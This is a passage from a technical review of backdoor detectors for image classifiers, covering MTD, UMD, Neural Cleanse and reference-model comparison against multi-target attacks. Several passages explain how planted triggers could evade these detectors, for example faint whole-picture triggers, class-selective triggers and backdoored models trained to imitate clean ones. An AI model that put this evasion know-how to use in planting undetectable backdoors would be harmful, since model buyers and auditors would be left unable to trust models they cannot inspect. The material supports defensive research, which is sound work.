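Harikumar and colleagues tested MTD on the same twelve models as Neural Cleanse. MTD classified all of them correctly, so its F1 score for recognising backdoored models was 1.0 on every collection. STS also scored 1.0 on GTSRB and YouTube Faces, while Neural Cleanse scored 0.0 on every collection.

MTD classified all twelve models correctly, which is very unlikely to be luck, but only four of them were clean. A detector that wrongly flags 30% of clean models would still pass all four about a quarter of the time. MTD's results on these four also can't show how it would do on other networks. STS made no mistakes on 100 clean models, then wrongly flagged two of the four in this test.

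The eight backdoored models are also very similar to each other. All use opaque square patches of random colours in one of two sizes, and the MNIST and CIFAR-10 models have the same seven target numbers. Harikumar and colleagues designed both the attack and the defence. *Defense Against Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks* is an anonymous manuscript marked as under double-blind review.

In a test on one ordinary BadNets backdoor, a CIFAR-10 model with a 4 × 4 trigger and a single target class, MTD marked only the right class. This matters because someone buying a model doesn't know how many classes a backdoor might target, so a detector that worked only on backdoors with many targets would be of limited use.

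### Similar classes share a shortcut

MTD was much less successful at naming the target classes. The last column shows the score of a useless detector that marks every class:

| Collection | MTD, 4 × 4 trigger | MTD, 8 × 8 trigger | Marking every class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| GTSRB | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| YouTube Faces | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

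On traffic signs and faces, MTD does no better than marking every class. The MNIST scores may also be too high. Harikumar and colleagues say they used δ = 0.1 in all their experiments, but in their comparison of δ values, the scores of 0.92 and 1.0 are for δ = 0.01. At δ = 0.1, the scores are 0.82 for the small trigger and 0.93 for the large one, and marking all ten classes would also score 0.82. Only the CIFAR-10 results are clearly good whichever δ they used.

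For the GTSRB model with 4 × 4 triggers, *Defense Against Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks* lists the 42 classes, out of 43, that MTD marked. They include 29 of the 30 targets and all 13 clean classes, so the only class that MTD passed was a target.

Harikumar and colleagues attribute the false alarms to similarity between classes. A shortcut to "speed limit 70" may also work for "speed limit 80", which looks almost the same. The backdoor targeted the limits of 30, 50, 60, 70 and 120 km/h, but not those of 20, 80 and 100. It also targeted several signs with arrows other than "keep right" and "keep left", which were clean.

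This explanation covers six of the 13 clean classes. It may also apply to five others, which are triangular warning signs like many of the targets. The remaining two, the stop sign and the priority road sign, don't look much like any other sign in the collection. The high threshold may have contributed, since with 43 classes a pattern can pass even if it divides the pictures evenly between two of them.

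As Harikumar and colleagues write out the algorithm, MTD marks the class it searched for whenever the entropy is low, without checking that the classifier assigned the pictures to that class. A search for "keep left" might find a pattern that makes the classifier label most signs "turn left", and MTD would then mark "keep left". Adding this check would be easy and might remove some of the false alarms between similar classes.

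A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. With δ = 0.01, the score for the small trigger falls to 0.28 on GTSRB and to 0.02 on YouTube Faces, so MTD must miss most of the targets. With δ = 0.15, the GTSRB score is 0.82 for both triggers, the same as if MTD had marked every class as a target. Harikumar and colleagues chose 0.1 because it gave the most stable results on models whose targets they already knew, but a buyer doesn't know the targets and so can't tune the threshold this way.

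These errors matter less if a defender only wants to know whether to trust the model. The clean GTSRB and YouTube Faces models passed, probably because similar classes have no shortcut to share unless someone plants one. But MTD would be of little use on signs or faces to a defender who needs the list of targets, for instance to repair only those classes.

### The mask and the size of the trigger

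MTD depends heavily on its mask. When Harikumar and colleagues removed the mask on CIFAR-10, the F1 score fell from 1.0 to 0.0, both for detecting backdoored models and for identifying their target classes. The likely reason is that the search can then change every pixel slightly, and many tiny changes are enough to mislead even a clean model. The search can therefore succeed without finding the trigger, and it returns a pattern that works on only one image. When the mask limits the search to a small region, ordinary changes have much less effect, so the planted trigger becomes the easiest way to mislead the model.

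The mask size also fits the attack suspiciously well. On CIFAR-10 the mask is 8 × 8 pixels, the same size as the larger trigger, which a real defender wouldn't know. Harikumar and colleagues acknowledge that MTD may find only part of a trigger larger than the mask and that detection may suffer.

The MNIST results suggest that the mask doesn't have to fit the trigger exactly. MNIST images are 28 × 28 pixels, so the mask is 7 × 7, slightly too small for the 8 × 8 trigger, but MTD still recognised the model as backdoored. It also found the 4 × 4 triggers on CIFAR-10 with a mask four times their area.

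*Defense Against Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks* also answers the objection more directly by expanding the mask to cover the whole picture. To keep the number of altered pixels small, the search includes a penalty for every change, much like the penalty on trigger size in Neural Cleanse. Harikumar and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 model with triggers 16 pixels long and one pixel wide, and report that it worked. Only half of each trigger would have fit into the old mask.

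The result shows that the defender needn't guess the trigger's shape. It is weaker evidence about size, because a 16 × 1 strip has 16 pixels, the same as the 4 × 4 patch. The defender must also choose a weight for the penalty, and if the weight is too low, the search should behave as it did without a mask. Harikumar and colleagues tested only one model this way.

An attacker who knows about MTD could use a larger trigger, but a person would then notice it more easily. Faint triggers that cover the whole picture are a greater problem, because a search weighted toward triggers with few pixels is unlikely to find them. The hidden pictures in M-to-N and Marksman's triggers are both of this kind. Marksman's triggers also differ from picture to picture, so a recovered one might not work on other pictures at all.

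### Free placement helps the defender

If a trigger works only in the bottom right corner, a defender who places the mask in the top left will never find it, so the defender has to try many positions. On a 32 × 32 image, an 8 × 8 mask needs 36 positions to guarantee that one of them contains an entire 4 × 4 trigger. An 8 × 8 trigger requires the mask to be in exactly the right place, which can take up to 625 positions. Part of a trigger may be enough, so a defender could probably try fewer, but every search has to be repeated at each new position.

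With MTTA, one position should be enough, because the patch works wherever the defender puts the mask. In the BadNets test, by contrast, the trigger had a fixed position, which Harikumar and colleagues assumed the defender knew. For an unknown position, they suggest spreading nine masks over the picture. But nine 8 × 8 masks cover at most 576 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture, so a small trigger could lie between them. The mask over the whole picture also avoids this problem, though they tested it only on MTTA. MTD may therefore do better on MTTA than on a backdoor that is otherwise much simpler.

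### Triggers that work on only some pictures

Harikumar and colleagues accept that MTD can fail if the trigger doesn't transfer to other pictures, particularly if it works on only a small part of them. For example, an attacker might make it work on black cats but not on other cats, so that most of the defender's test pictures keep their normal classes. But the researchers think real classes are hard to divide so cleanly. Restricting the trigger this way would also give the attacker fewer chances to use the backdoor.

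Researchers simulated the attack with stop signs from GTSRB, darkening one group of pictures to resemble a cloudy day and brightening another to resemble a sunny day. They trained the backdoor only on the dark group, but it still worked on the bright group 78% of the time on average. They conclude that any trigger MTD recovers would transfer to a large share of its test pictures.

But MTD's threshold assumes 90%, and at 78% the verdict depends on where the other 22% of the pictures go. If they all end up in one class, the entropy is

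−0.78 log₂ 0.78 − 0.22 log₂ 0.22 = 0.76 bits,

which is below the threshold of 1.01 for 43 classes, so MTD would detect the backdoor. If they spread evenly over the other 42 classes, the entropy is 1.95 bits and MTD would miss it. An even spread over just three classes already gives 1.11 bits.

In the simulation, all the pictures were stop signs. When the trigger failed, the model probably still classified the picture as a stop sign, which would put most of the 22% in one class. A defender's test pictures come from all 43 classes, and those on which the trigger fails would mostly keep their own labels, so the entropy would be closer to 1.95. But a mixture of dark and bright pictures would raise the share on which the trigger works. If half the pictures were dark and the trigger always worked on them, the share would be 89%, almost at the assumed level. Harikumar and colleagues report the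 attack's success rate in this test but not whether MTD flagged the model, so the 78% figure doesn't establish whether MTD would detect the backdoor. If the recovered triggers transferred as often as the real one, 78% would be well above the limit of one half that Xiang and colleagues use.

Brightness also divides the pictures only weakly, because a model that has learned to ignore differences in light will tend to respond to the trigger on bright signs even if it learned the trigger on dark ones. The true class divides them much more sharply. In Gao and colleagues' test of STRIP, a trigger meant to work on images from seven other CIFAR-10 classes rarely worked on ships and trucks.

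The same problem arises with all-to-X backdoors. With the three groups used earlier, the trigger would send 40% of an even mix of pictures to one class and 30% to each of two others, giving an entropy of 1.57 bits, about twice the threshold for ten classes. An all-to-all backdoor would have the maximum entropy, 3.32 bits, so its trigger would look like an ordinary change. MTD can therefore handle any number of targets only if each has its own trigger, as in MTTA.

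A defender could correct for this by computing the entropy separately for each true class. An all-to-all trigger sends cats to "deer", for example, so the entropy for cats alone would be close to 0. This requires enough labelled pictures of every class but no extra searches. Xiang and colleagues' statistic already compares only pictures of the same class, while Harikumar and colleagues mix all the classes and report no test on all-to-X backdoors.

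## Which other detectors can handle many target classes?

MTD should miss all-to-all backdoors, but a detector called UMD (Unsupervised Model Detection; Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) can find them. It searches for a trigger for every pair of source and target class, then looks for a group of pairs that seem to share one trigger. The defender needs the model and 10 to 20 clean pictures per class, but no other models for comparison.

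### Counting pairs instead of classes

The order of a pair matters, because turning cats into deer is a different task from turning deer into cats. A model with C classes therefore has C × (C − 1) pairs, which is 90 for ten classes and 1,806 for 43.

An all-to-all backdoor affects 10 of the 90 class pairs when there are ten classes, and 43 of the 1,806 when there are 43. With C classes, a backdoor with a single trigger can affect at most one pair in C − 1, which is 11% for ten classes and 2.4% for 43. The median over all pairs therefore falls among the unaffected pairs, however many classes are targets.

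Comparing trigger sizes over pairs isn't enough, though, because some ordinary pairs also have small triggers. When Xiang and colleagues applied a median test directly to the pairs, it flagged all ten of their clean CIFAR-10 models. UMD therefore measures how well each recovered trigger transfers to other pairs. For two pairs a and b,

T(a, b) = share of pictures from b's source class that a's trigger sends to b's target class.

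If a backdoor shifts every class to the next one, a search for a trigger that turns cats into deer should recover something close to the planted trigger. Pasting that trigger onto images of ships turns them into trucks, so the transfer to the ship–truck pair is close to 1. In a clean model, there is no particular reason why a change that turns cats into deer would also turn ships into trucks, so the transfer should be low.

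UMD uses these values to select a group A of suspicious pairs. It tries to maximise

H(A) is the lowest average transfer between a pair in A and the rest of A, minus the highest average transfer from A to a pair outside it.

Suppose the ten pairs of the all-to-all backdoor transfer to each other 85% of the time, and to the most affected ordinary pair 10% of the time. The score is then 0.75. If UMD leaves out one of the ten, that pair has the highest transfer of any outside the group, and the score drops to about 0. If it adds an ordinary pair, the first term drops instead. UMD can therefore work out the size of the group without knowing how many targets there are. It starts with the two pairs that transfer best to each other, adds one pair at a time and keeps the group with the highest score. No two pairs in a group may have the same source class, since a single trigger can't turn cats into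 both deer and trucks.

This procedure selects a group even in a clean model, so UMD finally tests whether the group's triggers are unusually small. It takes the reciprocal of each size, which makes small triggers stand out as large values, and computes

r = (median of 1/size in the group − median of 1/size outside it) / (1.4826 × MAD outside it).

This resembles Neural Cleanse's anomaly index, except that the suspicious pairs don't affect the median and MAD they are compared with. Because it uses the group's median, one naturally easy pair, such as cat and dog, can't cause a false alarm on its own.

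The threshold rises with the number N of pairs outside the group:

threshold = Φ⁻¹(0.95^(1/N)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For a group of ten among 90 pairs, the threshold is about 3.2, and for a group of 43 among 1,806 it is about 4.0. Neural Cleanse uses 2 for any number of classes.

### How often UMD finds a backdoor

Xiang and colleagues tested UMD on 280 backdoored models and 30 clean ones, trained on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Each backdoor had one trigger, either a faint X across the whole picture or a small patch of random colours. These are the shares of CIFAR-10 models that three detectors judged correctly:

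| Model | UMD | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 90% | 60% | fixed at about 95% |
| All classes to one target | 90% | 55% | 100% |
| Two source classes, two targets | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Five source classes, five targets | 95% | 20% | 70% |
| Eight source classes, eight targets | 85% | 30% | 65% |
| All-to-all, random mapping | 95% | 30% | 45% |

UMD did about as well with ten targets as with one. On GTSRB, it found 80% of the backdoors with 20 targets and 100% with 43. On Imagenette, it found 75% with three targets and 100% with ten. Most of these rates come from only 20 models, so small differences between them mean little.

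Neural Cleanse did worse than chance on CIFAR-10, flagging 40% of the clean models but only 20% to 30% of those with several targets. K-Arm, another method that searches for triggers, came closest to UMD, but Xiang and colleagues chose its threshold so that it would falsely flag about 5% of the clean models. To do that, they had to know which models were clean, which a buyer wouldn't know.

UMD wrongly flagged four of the 30 clean models, or 13%, although its threshold was meant to allow only 5%. One reason may be that it ran twice on each model, once for faint patterns and once for patches, and flagged the model if either run detected a backdoor. Two independent tests at 5% would together wrongly flag almost 10% of clean models.

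MNTD, the meta-classifier that had detected most of Salem and colleagues' backdoors, detected none of the all-to-all backdoors on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB. Its training examples of backdoors were all all-to-one, and it detected just 45% of that type on CIFAR-10. A detector that doesn't look for an unusual class can still fail if its training examples don't resemble the attack.

On one graphics card, UMD took about 18 minutes to check a CIFAR-10 model, 2.5 hours for a GTSRB model and 4.3 hours for an Imagenette model. At the GTSRB speed, the YouTube Faces model would still take about three months.

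Knowing the pairs also helps with repair. Xiang and colleagues trained the models further on correctly labelled pictures containing the recovered triggers. On the CIFAR-10 models in which UMD had found several targets, this reduced the average attack success rate to 11.2% or less in every setting, while clean accuracy fell by at most 1.8 points. In Wang and colleagues' 2025 tests, the same kind of repair with triggers from Neural Cleanse left a ten-target attack with a 68.1% success rate, though the two studies' attacks weren't identical.

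### Several triggers in one model

MTTA is harder for UMD than an all-to-all backdoor because its seven triggers affect 63 of the 90 pairs. If UMD selected only one group of nine pairs, 54 of the 81 pairs outside it would also have a planted trigger. The median would then lie among the backdoored pairs, as it does with Neural Cleanse.

To handle separate triggers, UMD selects several groups, one after another, and compares each with the pairs that belong to no group. Xiang and colleagues tested this on ten CIFAR-10 models, each with three targets that had their own random patches, and selected five groups per model. UMD flagged all ten models and correctly identified 28 of the 30 triggers. It also accepted two groups unrelated to the backdoor.

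Neural Cleanse had handled three targets on MNIST, so three out of ten isn't a severe test. Still, five groups might just be enough for MTTA on CIFAR-10. If all five were correct, 18 backdoored pairs and 27 ordinary ones would remain. With four correct groups, 27 of each would remain. The GTSRB model with 30 targets would need at least 18 correct groups before the ordinary pairs outnumbered the backdoored ones. A defender doesn't know the number of targets, so they would have to select many groups and rely on the final test to reject the false ones.

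In these experiments, each patch had one randomly chosen position that stayed the same in every picture, so they don't test free placement. UMD should handle free placement without much trouble, because it uses Neural Cleanse's patch search. In a 2020 test by Harikumar and colleagues, Neural Cleanse found all 100 single-target backdoors with location-free triggers.

### Searching without choosing a target

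A search that doesn't need a target class would avoid going through every pair of source and target classes. In *Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the defender changes a picture so that the model no longer classifies it correctly, then records which class the model gives instead. In a backdoored model, the shortcut should make the prediction change sooner, and usually to the target class. For each source class, the method counts how often its changed pictures are assigned to each other class, then separates the frequent classes from the rare ones.

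This first stage took 0.27 seconds per GTSRB picture, while Neural Cleanse took 74.84. A slower second stage concentrates on the suspicious classes. It compares the model with a clean one trained on the defender's own pictures, so that the search avoids features both models use for ordinary classification.

Sun and colleagues' main comparison included an MNIST model with two targets. A trigger in the top right corner made the model classify an image as 8, and one in the lower left made it classify an image as 1. The full method found 99% of the poisoned classes, and Neural Cleanse found 89%. That is an improvement, but two targets out of ten are still within the range that Neural Cleanse can handle, and each trigger had a fixed position. With seven targets, pictures pushed away from "cat" might keep ending up in the same one or two classes, which would be enough to flag the model but not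 to list its targets.

Both UMD and this method use the model's weights to work out which pixels to change. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) studies a defender who sees only the predicted labels. It proves that two families of H possible models can match exactly in how often each candidate trigger works and how often each query returns each label. Yet finding a working trigger takes a number of queries proportional to log H in one family and to H in the other. A defender therefore can't use the attack success rate to work out how many queries they will need, although the proof uses specially constructed families with one known target class.

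### Detectors in the TrojAI competition

Most of the detectors described so far come from groups that also trained the test models. In IARPA's TrojAI programme, separate evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and ran the competing teams' programs on models the teams had never seen. Of the 19,264 models, 6,479 were for the five rounds on detecting backdoors in image classifiers. Teams could practise on public examples but couldn't adjust their thresholds to fit the test answers, whereas Harikumar and colleagues could when they chose δ for MTD.

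According to Reese and colleagues, trigger inversion's lead was clearest in the later phases, as the models grew. Weight analysis did best on smaller models when the teams had a reference set for comparison. These judgements cover the whole programme, which included language models and game-playing agents, so they are only weak evidence about backdoors with many target classes in image classifiers.

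The evaluators put up to four triggers in one image classifier, each with its own source and target class. They stopped at four because more triggers would have increased the risk of ordinary misclassifications, and they didn't want detectors to flag a model merely because it was badly trained. Such false alarms were a major problem throughout the programme.

Some models had two triggers for the same source class. For example, the model might classify a class 2 sign as class 3 if it has a red polygon on it, and as class 4 if the polygon is blue. Reese and colleagues expect more targets per source class to make triggers harder to discover, because a detector would have to find several and tell them apart. In MTTA's CIFAR-10 model, each source class has six or seven targets instead of two.

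Many TrojAI triggers were also more selective than MTTA's. The evaluators often trained the model to respond to a trigger only on images from the intended source class, by also putting the trigger on images from other classes and keeping their correct labels. Neural Cleanse and MTD could easily miss such triggers.

A search over pairs of source and target classes should suit these triggers better, but UMD may struggle too. It detected 80% of the CIFAR-10 backdoors that had only one source class and one target class, even though it always selects at least two pairs. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to "collateral damage", where the trigger also works on some source classes the attacker didn't choose. The TrojAI evaluators deliberately trained their models to avoid that side effect.

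The programme also varied the trigger's position. Some triggers were on the traffic sign and others were in the background. Another type worked only in a particular part of the picture, such as the bottom left of the sign, whereas a location-free trigger works from any position.

### Comparing a model with reference models

The remaining approach checks whether a model resembles others trained the same way, without searching for triggers or comparing classes with each other. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, imagine a consumer protection authority that anonymously orders a model from a training service. The authority supplies the training data and knows the training recipe, so it can train the comparison models itself.

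The backdoors in this study are semantic, meaning that the trigger is what the picture shows rather than a patch. The provider adds training pictures of something unrelated to the task and labels them as the target class. For instance, a CIFAR-10 model might learn to label fruit and vegetables as horses.

The authority proceeds as follows:

1. It trains a small pool of reference models, 14 clean and 14 with backdoors of its own choosing.
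2. It runs the suspect model and each clean reference model on the same set of probe images.
3. For each image, it compares the two models' raw class scores, z₁ and z₂, by their cosine distance, 1 − z₁·z₂ / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖). The standard deviation of these values over all the images serves as the distance between the models.
4. It takes the median distance to the clean models and flags the suspect if this exceeds a threshold.

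The authority sets the threshold on its own pool by maximising Youden's J:

J = share of backdoored models flagged + share of clean models passed − 1.

The detector described at the beginning, which flagged eight of ten backdoored models and three of ten clean ones, has a J of 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. A perfect detector has a J of 1, and one that flags every model has a J of 0, although its F1 score was 0.67.

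Berta and colleagues tried five kinds of probe image: training pictures, test pictures, random noise, adversarial examples and "inverted" images. They generated the inverted images so that the suspect model confidently assigns them to a class, although they look unlike its training pictures. In a model that had learned to classify fruit and vegetables as horses, the inverted images for "horse" looked like fruit.

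In most of the experiments, the backdoor had one target class. Berta and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 models with a different backdoor for each of the ten classes. They did this both with standard training and with adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand small misleading changes. The table gives Youden's J for their method and for SODA, an existing detector of semantic backdoors that looks for one unusual class:

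| Method | One target, standard | Ten targets, standard | One target, adversarial | Ten targets, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial examples | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Test pictures | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Training pictures | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| SODA | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.21 |

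With ten targets, every kind of probe image except random noise separated the clean and backdoored models perfectly. More targets can make a backdoor easier to detect if the method doesn't look for a single outlier, presumably because each extra backdoor moves the model further from the clean ones. The gain is modest, though. Each J comes from 28 models, so 0.86 means 26 were classified correctly and 1.00 means all 28 were.

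On standard models, SODA scored poorly with both one target (0.07) and ten (0.14). The adversarially trained models show the effect of extra targets much better, because SODA worked fairly well on them with one target (0.64) but fell to 0.21 with ten.

The threshold in the ten-target test came from reference models that also had ten targets, and a real authority couldn't count on such a match. This probably matters little, because a threshold set for one target should also catch models with ten backdoors if they lie further from the clean models than models with one backdoor do.

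It is less clear whether the method would detect MTTA. The pictures that trigger a semantic backdoor contain no patch, and neither do the authority's probe images. A model might respond to MTTA's patches but treat all other pictures almost exactly as a clean model does. Berta and colleagues suggest using their method alongside detectors designed for patches.

They also found that the method did worse on a collection of faces of 100 people, where the best J was 0.71. Inverted images, which had done well on CIFAR-10, scored only 0.07 there. A provider who knows the method can also train the backdoored model to imitate a clean one. On a mixed set of models that included such attempts, the best J was 0.72.

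Berta and colleagues estimate that the method takes about a hundred times as much computation as training a single model, because it needs a pool of reference models. The authority can reuse the pool as long as the task stays secret. A provider who saves money by training for fewer rounds than agreed could also cause a false alarm, although the authority might still want to know about the shortened training. Someone who downloads a finished model without its training data cannot build the reference pool.
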